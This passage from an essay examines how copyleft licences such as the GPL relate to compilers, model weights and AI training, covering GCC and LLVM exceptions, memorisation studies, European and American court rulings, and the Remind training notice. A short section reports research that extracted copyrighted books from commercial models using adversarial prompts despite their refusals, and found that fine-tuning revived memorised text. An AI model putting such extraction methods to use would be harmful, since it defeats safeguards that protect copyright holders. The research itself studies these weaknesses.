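An AI company that wanted to use GCC's method to control what customers do with a model's output would likewise have to own copyrighted material in that output.

In June 2009 GCC's developers supplemented the exception with a check that made the compiler refuse any plugin that did not declare itself GPL-compatible. One of them said the Foundation had been "very insistent" about this. Bonzini (2009), in *Add GPL compatibility check for plugins*, objected that the check went against the spirit of the exception, because people who wanted to run other plugins would have to modify GCC first. In the same thread, Kenner (2009) argued that a plugin is a derivative work of GCC if it uses GCC's data structures, but that the GPL prohibits only distributing such a mixture, not creating it. If Kenner is right, the GPL already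 covers many plugins directly, and the exception adds most when a separate program works on a saved file.

### Objections to the first version

Programmers on GCC's mailing list found problems within a day or two of the January announcement. According to Linux Today's *Developments in the GCC world*, which quoted the news site LWN, the objections delayed GCC's next release. Most of the objections concerned users who had no proprietary plugin but whose programs did not seem to fit the definitions.

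#### Code that does not use the library

Rennecke (2009), in *New GCC Runtime Library Exception*, pointed out that a file is an Independent Module only if it needs the Runtime Library or uses one of its interfaces, and many files do neither. His example was newlib, a C library for small devices. A newlib file that multiplies two numbers qualifies if GCC compiles the multiplication as a call to libgcc, but not if GCC writes it out in place and the file doesn't use libgcc for anything else. Read literally, the exception therefore gave less permission for files that didn't use the Runtime Library than for files that did.

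Taylor (2009) replied in the same thread that developers were free to combine the library with other code because the exception did not prohibit it. Rennecke answered that the lack of a prohibition was not enough, because the combined program contains GCC's code and, under copyright law, nobody may distribute it without a license that covers the combination.

Rennecke also thought that Taylor's reading would create a loophole. A developer could write a dummy file that only mentioned every routine in libgcc, link the two, and put the result under a license of their choice. If the developer could then combine it with any other code, including code produced by GCC and a proprietary optimizer, the eligibility condition would be useless.

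Rennecke had the better legal argument, because section 1 describes a particular combination and the plain GPL applies to everything else. Taylor was probably right about what the Foundation intended. He agreed that the wording was unclear and suggested asking the SFLC to clarify it. Rennecke proposed a definition under which any file not based on the library would qualify, whether or not it used the library.

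The Foundation did not adopt it, and the definition of an Independent Module is the same in version 3.1 as in the January text. But under the Foundation's FAQ, a source file is an Independent Module if none of its code comes from GCC's libraries, which is what both men wanted. As with gperf's seven lines, users have to rely on the publisher's explanation. That is reasonably safe in practice, but it would be better to have the same rule in the license text.

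#### Assembly code and Java bytecode

In the January text, a Compilation Process starts with code in "a high-level, non-intermediate language". Assembly language is not high-level, and Rennecke noted that many libraries include a few handwritten assembly files. Those files could not go through a Compilation Process under that definition, so the whole program could lose the exception.

Java programs had a similar problem. GCC's Java compiler, GCJ, could turn Java bytecode into machine code. Developers normally produced the bytecode with another compiler, ECJ, whose license was incompatible with the GPL. Florian Weimer (2009) argued in the mailing list discussion that bytecode looked more like an intermediate representation than a high-level language. If so, ECJ would be part of the Compilation Process, and anyone distributing a Java program compiled this way would have to use a license compatible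 with GPL version 3.

Taylor (2009), in *GCC Runtime Library Exception*, summarized the objections on 30 January and suggested two solutions for Java. The Foundation could adopt a general rule accepting any input to GCC that came exclusively from programs not derived from GCC, or it could treat Java bytecode as a high-level language. Taylor thought the general rule would not weaken the exception's purpose, because a proprietary optimizer working on GCC's own intermediate representation would still fail the test.

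The Foundation chose the narrower solution. Version 3.1, published on 31 March 2009, changed only the definition of the Compilation Process. The process now starts with Java bytecode or with "non-intermediate languages designed for human-written code". The new wording includes assembly language, and according to the FAQ, running hand-written assembly code through an assembler is a Compilation Process.

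Paolo Bonzini was unimpressed that this had taken two months and asked about the bytecode of Microsoft's .NET platform. Myers (2009) replied that the Foundation could consider changing the exception if someone wanted to add a similar compiler for C# to GCC. GCC has since dropped GCJ, but a 2026 copy of its source code still contains version 3.1 of the exception, with the special case for Java.

LLVM, a rival collection of compiler tools, has its own intermediate representation, which was harder to classify. Taylor noted that it is clearly documented and that some people write it by hand, so it might count as a high-level language. But he knew of nobody who planned to feed it to GCC, and he was willing to leave the question until someone did. The phrase "designed for human-written code" weakens the argument that LLVM's format qualifies, since people can write it but its main purpose is to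 pass programs between parts of a compiler.

#### Other compilers that contain libgcc

Weimer also imagined a compiler under the QPL, a free software license incompatible with the GPL. If this compiler were itself linked with libgcc, it would be a work based on GCC, so no compilation with it could be Eligible. He complained that the Foundation was making things easy for proprietary developers while "leaving projects behind" if they used other free licenses.

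The complaint is partly unfair, because a proprietary compiler that contained libgcc would have the same problem. But that makes the drafting look worse, since anyone who builds a proprietary compiler with GCC is likely to end up with some libgcc code in it, and on Weimer's reading this would disqualify compilers that the FAQ approves. The Foundation presumably meant compilers that use GCC for some of the compiling, not those that merely contain a libgcc routine, such as one for multiplication.

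Rennecke suggested that any software could take part in an Eligible process if its source code was available and the Foundation recognized its license as free. This would have helped Weimer's QPL compiler and ECJ while still excluding proprietary optimizers. The Foundation still required GPL compatibility. Taylor's summary did not mention the problem of compilers that contain libgcc, and version 3.1 did not address it.

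Weimer (2009) raised another difficulty that July in *Compiling programs licensed under the GPL version 2 with GCC 4.4*. He doubted that operating system vendors could distribute programs licensed only under version 2 of the GPL after compiling them with the new GCC. Version 2 excuses distributors from supplying the source code of standard system libraries, but not if they ship those libraries with the program, as operating system vendors do. The GCC exception waives conditions on the Foundation's libraries, but it could not resolve this alone because the Foundation cannot waive the conditions on somebody else's program.

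### LLVM: an exception for a permissive license

Chisnall (2009), a programmer who had worried about the new GCC terms, noticed that they treated two LLVM-based compilers differently. A developer could combine proprietary optimizations with Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, and still link the program with GCC's libraries. A developer who used the same optimizations with llvm-gcc, which combined LLVM with parts of GCC, would lose the exception. Chisnall did not mind, since it only meant that people who wanted proprietary optimizations could not also benefit from GCC's code.

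LLVM has never used copyleft, and companies may build proprietary products from it. But permissive licenses also have conditions, usually about giving credit. LLVM's original license required anyone who distributed a program containing LLVM code to reproduce its copyright notice. In *RFC*, Lattner (2015) considered this requirement reasonable for someone who built part of the compiler into a product, but not for someone who had only compiled an app with Clang.

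LLVM's first solution was to offer its runtime libraries under the MIT license as well, which the project believed did not require a notice in compiled programs. This made it hard to move code from the compiler into the libraries, because the people who wrote that code had not agreed to the MIT license. The project may also have been wrong about the notice. Thiem (2017), in *Runtime library components licensing / MIT License / credit requirements*, observed that the MIT license requires its notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software" and does not exempt compiled copies.

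Lattner proposed putting everything under version 2.0 of the Apache License, another permissive license, with an exception for embedded code. He cited GCC's exception as a precedent. Section 4 of the Apache License, which Sony's *License Statement (20)* reproduces, requires people who redistribute a work to (a) include a copy of the license, (b) mark any files they changed, (c) keep the copyright notices in source code, and (d) pass on the contents of any NOTICE file.

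The exception, as published in SPDX's *LLVM Exception*, waives conditions (a), (b) and (d) when parts of LLVM end up in a program "as a result of your compiling your source code". Condition (c) needs no waiver because it applies only to source code. The exception's second paragraph deals with conflicts between the Apache License and GPL version 2.

Lattner (2017) explained in *RFC #3* why the LLVM project cared about a few missing notices. People who used Clang would not necessarily know that their programs contained LLVM code, so many would violate the license by accident. The project was not very concerned about getting credit, but if violations became common, it might have trouble enforcing the license's other terms. Sill had similarly doubted in 1988 that the Foundation could enforce Bison terms that users had no reason to notice.

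LLVM's drafts also dropped the kind of condition that GCC's exception imposes on how a program is compiled. Lattner's 2015 wording applied "if you use this Software to compile your source code", so it would have helped only people who compiled with LLVM. The final text does not mention which compiler the developer used. LLVM had no copyleft to protect with such a condition, and the project wanted makers of proprietary compilers to be able to use its libraries too.

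In the 2017 discussion, a developer named David pointed out that the Apache License does not define "compiling". If the word did not include linking, the exception might not cover library code that the linker added, and a simple command like `c++ -static foo.cc` could lead to many accidental violations. Lattner replied that the exception was meant to cover this case. LLVM's developer policy now explains that nobody has to credit LLVM for library code that the compiler included automatically.

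A developer who falls outside LLVM's exception only has to add some notices, whereas one who falls outside GCC's may have to release an entire program under the GPL. But LLVM's exception took longer to introduce. Contributors to LLVM keep their copyrights, so the project had to get each contributor's agreement to the new license or replace their code. According to the LLVM Foundation's *Community Health & Infrastructure*, the license took effect in January 2019, more than three years after Lattner's proposal. It now covers over 99 percent of contributions, and a small part of the code is still under the old terms.

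## Model weights that contain copylefted code

A programmer posted a language model called laam ("linux as a model") on a forum run by the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software. The model only outputs the source code of Linux 1.0, the 1994 version of the kernel, which is licensed under version 2 of the GPL. The programmer offered the model's 5 million weights under the permissive MIT license.

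As mjbommar explained in *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, laam was a protest against the Initiative's draft definition of open source AI. It complied with the draft although its training data was under the GPL. mjbommar asked whether somebody could drop 5 percent of the files from Ghostscript, a copylefted program, compress the rest and release the archive under the Apache License. Hardly anyone would say yes, and mjbommar thought laam's weights were likewise a compressed form of the kernel.

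### Whether laam's weights are a covered work

Without Bison's license exception, the parsers it generates would fall under the GPL because they contain Bison's parser skeleton. If laam's weights contain the kernel, they fall under the GPL too. The MIT notice doesn't change the license on the kernel's code, because mjbommar doesn't own that code.

Bison, though, copies part of itself into each parser, while laam's training program reads the kernel as input. That makes gperf the closer precedent, because the GNU Project treats gperf's output as derived from the input keyword file, which the output contains. mjbommar did not make this comparison, which is an inference from the GNU Project's documents. Like the comparison with an archive, it implies that the training program's license doesn't matter and that the kernel's license still applies to the kernel code in the file.

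American copyright law doesn't require a copy to be directly readable, so model weights aren't ruled out just because nobody can read C code in them. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that the statute also counts as copies objects from which people can perceive or reproduce a work "with the aid of a machine". A compressed archive, like model weights, is unreadable without software.

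Laam is an easy case because its maker built it to output one known program. Even the developers of a general-purpose model usually can't tell from its weights which works it contains, so researchers have to test for particular texts.

### How researchers measure memorization

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the weights determine a probability for every possible next token, and separate software picks one, either taking the most likely or drawing at random. Memorization means that the weights give a passage from the training data such high probabilities that the model can reproduce it. Getting the model to output the passage is called extraction.

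Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

```
p = p1 × p2 × p3 × ... × p50
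```

Here `p1` is the probability of the first correct token, `p2` is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A model that gave every correct token a 90 percent chance would reproduce the whole passage only about once in 200 tries. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if `p` was at least 0.1 percent, or one try in a thousand. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation, which for *The Great Gatsby* meant about 27,000 overlapping passages.

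The one-in-a-thousand threshold is far above what chance would produce. Lemley and Cooper describe a check on text the models could not have memorized, such as sequels published after training. The probabilities for that text were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, which had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. When given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter*, it generated a copy of the 304-page book that was a 99.2 percent match. Most of the differences were formatting or American spelling. Lemley and Cooper tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which Meta had also used in training, and got a new story that mentioned some of Kadrey's characters.

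Commercial services add filters and train their models to refuse such requests. According to Lemley and Cooper, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) still extracted large parts of books from four of these models. They needed adversarial prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3.

#### What fine-tuning brings back

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. It then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books, giving them summaries but none of the books' text, and sampled 100 answers for each summary.

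Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's answers matched an average of 7.4 percent of a book's words, counting only matches of at least five words in a row. No match was longer than 26 words. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models began to reproduce passages from books by more than 30 other authors. Their answers matched an average of 48.5 percent of a book's words, and 85 to 90 percent for some books, with single matches of more than 460 words.

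The averages exaggerate the copying. About three quarters of the matched words came from runs of five to nine words, which would seldom matter in court, and under 6 percent came from runs of fifty or more. But some individual results are hard to dismiss. For GPT-4o, runs of fifty words or more covered 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

Murakami's novels don't contain the text of *Coraline*, so it must already have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered very little. The original Llama 3.1 405B model reproduced books readily. The version trained to follow instructions hardly did, but fine-tuning it on Murakami restored most of the lost ability. A chatbot's refusal to recite a file is therefore poor evidence that the file is missing from its weights.

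#### From books to code

These experiments used books, and their rates may not hold for software. Lemley and Cooper note that models also memorize code, and that repetition in the training data makes memorization more likely. Kernel files are plausible candidates for memorization because many copies exist online. mjbommar also pointed to GPT-4o and a file from a later kernel, but one example is weak evidence of how often models memorize such files.

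A study of how much GPL-covered code a model has memorized would have to exclude the license notices. Models often memorize the standard copyright notice in books because so many books carry it, and the GPL header is repeated at the top of source files in the same way. A model that reproduces the header has not necessarily memorized any of the code below it.

### Whether weights are a copy in law

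Two European courts gave opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or dealt in, and the judge held that it was not. In a passage quoted by Wiggin (2025), the judge called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training and found that they did not store any of Getty's works.

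The ruling is narrow because, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, both sides had agreed that the weights do not store visual information from the training images, so the judge did not have to decide whether the model had memorized them. No one could agree to that about laam. Under the judge's reasoning, a model that does store the work might well be an infringing copy. Getty has appealed, and the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

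The Munich case concerned song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced when prompted. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI and largely won. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reported that the court found infringement in both the model and its outputs. The court also granted an injunction and ordered disclosure.

OpenAI had relied on the European exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyze them. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court rejected this defense because memorization serves no mining purpose and leaves a reproduction in the trained model. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Preiss and Hersey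 (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to focus on whether memorization counts as reproduction.

The Munich court repeated its view in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some information but still count as copies. This is weaker confirmation than a ruling by another court would be, because both cases were before the same chamber (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

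#### The American question

Lemley and Cooper found no American ruling on whether weights contain a copy. American courts have rejected only the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, which the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called "nonsensical". A derivative work must be substantially similar to the original's protected expression, and training a model on a program doesn't by itself make the model similar to it.

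Under the GPL's output rule, whether the license covers a file also depends only on what the file contains, although the courts were not applying that rule. By the same logic, training on GPL-covered code shouldn't put the weights under the GPL unless the weights contain some of that code.

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to decide whether a model contains a copy of a work by asking how easily someone can extract it. On that test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. They are tentative about works that emerge only once in about a thousand tries. They reason that if the one matching answer was already stored in the model, then so were the other 999, and the model would contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They find it more natural to say that the model generates all the answers when prompted.

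They also provide the best reply to this argument. The memorized passage may have a probability of one in a thousand, while each alternative has a probability of one in a hundred million, so it stands out. A search for the most likely whole passage can often find it on the first try, without relying on luck. How easily a work can be extracted therefore depends on the search software as well as the weights. A developer could publish weights under the MIT license in good faith, and someone using better search software could later find that the weights had contained GPL-covered code.

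Others take stronger positions on either side. The US Copyright Office has said that whatever the weights contain is a fixed copy, and Cooper has argued elsewhere, with the law professor James Grimmelmann, that models that memorize works are copies of them. Haviv and colleagues, whom Lemley and Cooper criticize, argue that the law should distinguish memorization from copying. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, including *Kadrey*, though he had no clients as of July 2026. The article's conclusion does little to help those companies, because it accepts that some published models contain infringing copies unless a defense applies.

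If weights contain a copy of a work, they can infringe even if the model never outputs it, and each download makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper think this exposes publishers of open-weight models to more liability than companies that keep their weights private. They consider that result bad policy but a natural reading of the statute. They suggest that courts might disregard a copy that users can't practically reach. That would mostly help closed services, because a company's output filter doesn't come with the downloaded weights, and the person who downloads them can choose any search method or fine-tune the model.

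### Why fair use comes first

If copying code to train a model is fair use, the developer needs no permission for it and doesn't have to meet a license's conditions on that copying. This would be true even if the license were written specifically to control training.

The ordinary GPL lets people copy and modify a program in private, so a company that trains on the Linux kernel and keeps the weights on its own servers faces little legal risk under version 2, whether or not training is fair use. Fair use matters most to a developer who publishes weights containing kernel code, because that developer needs it to excuse both the copy in the weights and its distribution.

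The two best-known rulings dealt with training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books used to train the Claude models. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* recounts that in June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on legally acquired books was fair use, calling it "quintessentially transformative", but refused to excuse Anthropic for downloading and keeping pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 for each of some 482,000 books. The settlement covers only past conduct and excludes claims about the models' output.

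In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another federal trial judge in the same district also found training to be fair use and treated Meta's pirated downloads as part of that training. Lemley and Cooper note that the judge stressed that the plaintiffs had offered little evidence of harm to the market for their books, so a better-prepared plaintiff might win.

Free software developers would have trouble using either opening. They publish their code for anyone to download, so piracy is seldom an issue, and they often charge nothing for it, so lost sales are hard to show. The Qt Company could make a better case, because it sells commercial licenses and might lose some of those sales to a model that supplied the same code. Much of the size of the *Bartz* settlement was due to statutory damages, which American law allows only for works registered with the Copyright Office. A project that had never registered its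 code would have to prove its actual losses or the infringer's profits.

These rulings do not settle the law. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a decision against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had copied material from Thomson Reuters to build a rival legal research tool (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training*, 2026). The judges pointed out that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect plaintiffs in generative AI cases to cite it anyway (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Fair use is also central to the lawsuit that authors and newspapers have brought against OpenAI. The music industry filed a brief in that lawsuit in November 2026 (Cooke, *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle*, 2026).

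*Bartz* and *Kadrey* do not clearly answer the question about published weights. Lemley and Cooper think many of the arguments for training also apply to a copy that stays latent in the model. But a model, unlike a training set, is usually a product or the basis of one. Cooper and colleagues add that the analysis changes when a developer shares the weights with others. Liu and colleagues argue that courts have relied on safeguards against reproduction, and that their own experiments show these safeguards failing.

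The defense looks hopeless for laam. The model takes a whole program and only reproduces it, so its use of the program is hard to call transformative. The defense is much stronger for a general-purpose model that happens to retain a few kernel files.

Copyright rules in other countries may leave more room for the GPL. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, explain that the European Union lets companies do text and data mining on works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, while the British exception covers only noncommercial research. They argue that training generative models isn't text and data mining. For memorized code, the Munich court's position is enough without that argument. Under it, a company that published weights containing such code in Germany would need a license, and for GPL-covered code that license is the GPL.

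### How a large model differs from laam

The maker of laam has a simple remedy, which is to replace the MIT license with the GPL and meet the GPL's other terms, as the distributor of a Bison parser once had to. The same remedy might not work for a large model, even if a court found that it contained a few kernel files.

Published estimates of how much training text models memorize range from 0.1 to 10 percent, and Lemley and Cooper warn that each figure depends on the model and the test. Even a small share can include code under many licenses. A model might contain one passage from the Linux kernel, whose license requires the whole work to be under version 2 of the GPL, and another from a program available only under version 3. No single license satisfies both, so copyleft, applied strictly, would stop the developer from distributing the weights at all, even though that is not its purpose.

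The developer also couldn't easily remove the copylefted code from the weights. Bison users could cut out the GNU parser because it sat in one place in a readable file. Researchers generally can't tell which weights hold a given passage, and attempts to remove one are unreliable and can damage the model in other ways. The developer might have to train a new model without the code.

A written exception would also be harder to arrange. The Free Software Foundation could exempt Bison's output because it owned the skeleton. A model's developer may have rights in the weights, but it doesn't own the code in the training data, so the code's owners would have to give permission. The LLVM project also had to ask many owners, but it knew who they were. A model's developer would first have to find out which works the model had memorized. Lemley and Cooper report that testing about 0.1 percent of one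 collection of books on the Llama models took more than a year of graphics processor time.

A copyright owner has an easier task because they only need to test their own work. The kernel's developers could run Cooper's procedure on their source files with any open-weight model. If they could extract whole files with little effort, they could argue that the weights contain part of the kernel, just as a Bison parser contains part of Bison. If they found only a few common lines, the situation would be closer to that of gperf and its seven lines. They would have no evidence that the weights contain a copy of the files they couldn't extract.

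## Attempts to extend copyleft through training

Some free software developers want training on their code to trigger copyleft, whether or not anyone can find that code in the model. In February 2026, for example, the README of Remind, a calendar program under version 2 of the GPL, prohibited training an AI model on the program's source code "unless all of the output of said model" was released under the same license.

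The Free Software Foundation once made a similar demand of Bison users and later dropped it. But every parser Bison generated contained the Foundation's skeleton code, while most model output contains nothing from Remind.

### The argument for the Remind notice

The notice placed a condition on using any amount of Remind's source code to train a model. It also stated, as a matter of copyright law, that anything such a model produces "is a derived product of Remind". Under these terms, a company that had trained a model on one Remind file among billions of others would have had to put every answer from the model under the GPL, including recipes and translations.

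Remind's author, Dianne Skoll, explained the purpose in a comment on the news site LWN, signed dskoll (2026). Skoll objected to "copyleft washing", in which somebody passes copylefted code through a model and treats the result as free of the license, even if it is very similar to the original.

In the thread that rfontana began, a commenter called farnz gave the example of OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers. It exists because a manufacturer built its product on Linux and had to release the source code. With a model trained on all free software, the manufacturer could have generated its own router system without releasing any source code. Any changes the model made to existing code would have made copying harder to prove. farnz expected large copyright owners to strike deals with AI companies, while free software projects would have to find and sue infringers themselves.

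Another commenter, kleptog, was not worried, because most code is functional and a given problem has only a few good solutions. In kleptog's view, taking an algorithm from the Linux kernel for another product is not infringement, and the GPL is there to stop people from taking the whole kernel.

Both have a point, because they have different cases in mind. If the router system repeats protected kernel code, the kernel's developers already have a claim, though perhaps an expensive one to prove. If it only does the same job, they have no claim, just as the Foundation has none against someone who studies Bison's parsers and writes a new skeleton. The Remind notice would have covered both cases and made proof much easier, since Skoll would only have had to show that Remind was in the training data.

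### Fontana's objection and the new wording

Richard Fontana, a lawyer who advised the Free Software Foundation while it drafted version 3 of the GPL, objected on LWN. Posting as rfontana (2026), in *Is it free software?*, he wrote that the notice probably turned Remind's license into something other than the ordinary GPL. He was first inclined to think the new license was not a free one. He also considered that the notice might simply contradict the GPL.

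The Foundation's definition of free software includes the freedom to study and change a program (freedom 1) and to distribute modified versions (freedom 3). NYKevin (2026) argued in the same thread that a blanket ban on training violates both. Such a ban would stop someone from training a small model on a single program and sharing its output under that program's own license.

Remind's notice would have allowed that, so it was closer to copyleft than to a ban. But it was stricter in another way than the GPL, which lets people keep their modified versions private. Read literally, the notice required the release of all output, so a user who asked the model for help with a private letter would have put the model's developer in breach.

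Skoll replaced the notice the same day with wording that another commenter, epa, had suggested. Skoll did not want Remind to be nonfree, but still wanted to limit training as far as copyright law allows. The new notice calls it "not yet settled" whether a model trained on Remind is a derivative work. It says that if the model is a derivative work, and fair use or an equivalent doctrine does not apply, people may distribute it only under version 2 of the GPL.

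Fontana said this "seems OK". He pointed out that the old notice was about a model's output and the new one is about the model itself, and that either can be a derivative work without the other being one. Skoll then considered mentioning output in the new notice too.

As epa said, the new text only spells out the legal position that already applies to any GPL-covered program. Only developers who publish their weights would have to comply, so it would have little effect on the companies with the most widely used models, which keep the weights on their own servers.

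### The original notice and the output rule

The GPL's output rule does not fit this situation exactly, because a person who gets an answer from a language model is running the model, not Remind. For Remind's license to cover the answer under that rule, the model would have to be a work based on Remind, which on the analysis of weights above means that it contains some of Remind's code. The answer would also have to contain some of that code.

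The original notice omitted both steps. Another LWN commenter, taladar, described two extreme models that show why those steps matter. One is a single bit recording whether the training text had an odd or even number of characters. The other is a folder of all the training files, from which a program picks passages at random. Most people would agree that the first does not infringe copyright and the second does. Under the original notice, the GPL would have covered everything either model produced.

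Skoll had an even weaker claim than the hardware toolmaker whose wish the GNU Project called legally impossible, because people using the model might never have run Remind, whereas the toolmaker's users had run the tool.

A further difficulty, which Skoll mentioned, is that American law gives no copyright in material that a machine produces without human creativity. If nobody owns an answer, putting it under the GPL has no effect, because people can copy it without permission and ignore the terms. A commenter called rgmoore pointed out that such an answer can still infringe somebody else's copyright. So if an answer copies protected code from Remind, Skoll could already rely on the ordinary GPL.

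One participant, Wol, suggested stating the claim as the authors' opinion in the license file. An opinion would not make the output derivative. It might still help a little if a model did reproduce Remind's code, because the company would find it harder to plead innocent infringement.

### Who may add a restriction

Version 2 of the GPL lets people copy and modify a program without requiring them to promise anything about a model's output, so the original Remind notice looks like a further restriction. Whether Skoll could add one depends on who owns the code.

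Bradley Kühn worked on GCC's exception and is now at the Software Freedom Conservancy. In *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware*, Kühn (2026) writes that the ban on further restrictions binds people who pass a program on, but not a sole author who owns all the copyright. Such an author can offer even a self-contradictory license. Kühn's example is a program under "GPLv2, except that commercial modification and redistribution is strictly prohibited". He says its users are "basically stuck" and have to follow the strictest reading.

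If Skoll owns all of Remind, the original notice could have been a valid condition, although the license would no longer have been the plain GPL. If Remind includes code that other people contributed under GPL version 2 and still own, Skoll needs their permission to distribute that code and cannot add restrictions to it. Someone who contributes a patch or publishes a modified Remind also cannot attach a training condition to the whole program.

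Even a sole copyright owner's condition matters only to people who need the owner's permission, and American developers may not need it because of fair use. In the European Union, a notice like Skoll's might count as an opt-out from text and data mining if a court accepted its form.

The right to remove further restrictions under GPL version 3 was meant to protect users from authors who add them. *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink* (Kühn, 2022) quotes a message in which Fontana recalled that this was "the whole point" of the clause. Any recipient could then delete a Remind notice attached to version 3.

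A federal trial court in California disagreed. The database company Neo4j had released a product under the GNU Affero General Public License version 3, which has the same clause on further restrictions as the closely related GPL version 3, and had added the Commons Clause, which restricts selling the software. John Mark Suhy, a former business partner, removed the Commons Clause, and the court held that he had no right to do so. In a passage quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*, it reasoned that "you" in the license means the licensee, so the ban on further restrictions does not bind the licensor.

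That reasoning works for the ban but not for the separate sentence that lets recipients remove restrictions. Kühn argues that this sentence would mean little unless it applied to the original licensor. His is the better reading, though he was an expert witness for the defense. The case ended in a voluntary dismissal, so no appeals court has decided the question. Anyone who deletes a training condition from a version 3 program is probably within their rights but could still be sued.

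The Free Software Foundation kept to its position in 2026, when it told the makers of the office suite OnlyOffice that users could remove a requirement to keep the product's logo, according to Slashdot's *FSF to OnlyOffice*. The Foundation would presumably say the same about a training condition, even if it sympathized with the aim.

### Other terms about training

Developers can attach the *NoAiLicense Addendum* to several common licenses, including version 3 of the GPL. It has much the same trigger as the Remind notice but a harsher consequence, because it forbids outright any use of the software to "train, improve, teach, extend, validate, build, create, or otherwise help" machine learning. Read literally, this would stop a programmer from writing an AI program in a text editor that carried the addendum. Under GPL version 3, the addendum is a further restriction of the kind the Foundation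 says recipients may remove.

The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License*, by contrast, does not cover the software's output, and "no contributor claims any rights to it". This resembles the unconditional exception in Bison 1.24. But contributors can give up only their own rights. If a model under this license reproduced a kernel file, the kernel's developers would still have their rights to that file.

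The license also lets people use the software under version 3 of the Affero GPL instead, and lists two of its own sections that still apply if they do. The section on output is not one of them, so someone who chose that option would apparently get the GPL's ordinary output rule rather than the broader disclaimer.

In *Free/Open licences and large language models*, Pirinen thinks developers do not need new licenses. In Pirinen's view, existing licenses already let people train a model on the material, but their terms apply if the model generates a more or less verbatim copy. This is close to the output rule, and it would leave Skoll to prove each copy, a burden the original notice was meant to avoid.

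### The Free Software Foundation's request to Anthropic

In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation published a response to a notice about the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement. It had received the notice because Anthropic's training datasets included *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Richard Stallman. The Foundation holds a copyright in the book, which is licensed under the GNU Free Documentation License, a copyleft license for manuals and other texts.

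As quoted in Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the Free Software Foundation urged Anthropic and other developers who train on huge datasets downloaded from the internet to provide their models to users "in freedom". It said every user should receive the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code of the accompanying software.

Slashdot's word "threatens" is too strong. The Foundation wrote that if it took part in such a lawsuit and found its copyright and license violated, it "would certainly request user freedom as compensation". It did not announce a lawsuit or say that Anthropic had violated the license. It reported, without disputing, the court's finding that training was fair use. In a discussion reproduced by Hacker News' *FSF Threatens Anthropic over Infringed Copyright*, a commenter who claimed to be a former director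 of the Foundation read it as a statement of principle. The Foundation thinks models should be free for the same reasons as other software.

A legal claim based on this book would be difficult. The lawsuit concerned downloads from two pirate libraries, according to the *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* from the United States District Court for the Northern District of California. But the Foundation lets everyone copy *Free as in Freedom*, so even downloading it from a pirate library may not have infringed copyright.

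Some commenters replied that the book's license does not put it in the public domain, and that anyone who distributes a modified version must use the same license. They are right about the license, but that requirement would help the Foundation only if Claude's weights contained a modified version of the book and Anthropic distributed them. Anthropic sells access to Claude but does not distribute the weights. A user who got a long passage of the book in an answer might have a better argument, but only about that passage.

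Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* treats as an open question whether a court would order a company to release a model. The two sides could agree to a release in a settlement, which is how GPL disputes often end. A manufacturer that has shipped GPL-covered code without the source needs the copyright owner's permission to keep selling its product, so it has a reason to comply. Anthropic has no such reason if fair use covers its training. Anthropic's settlement also pays only a modest sum per book, so the copyright owner of a single book has very little bargaining power.

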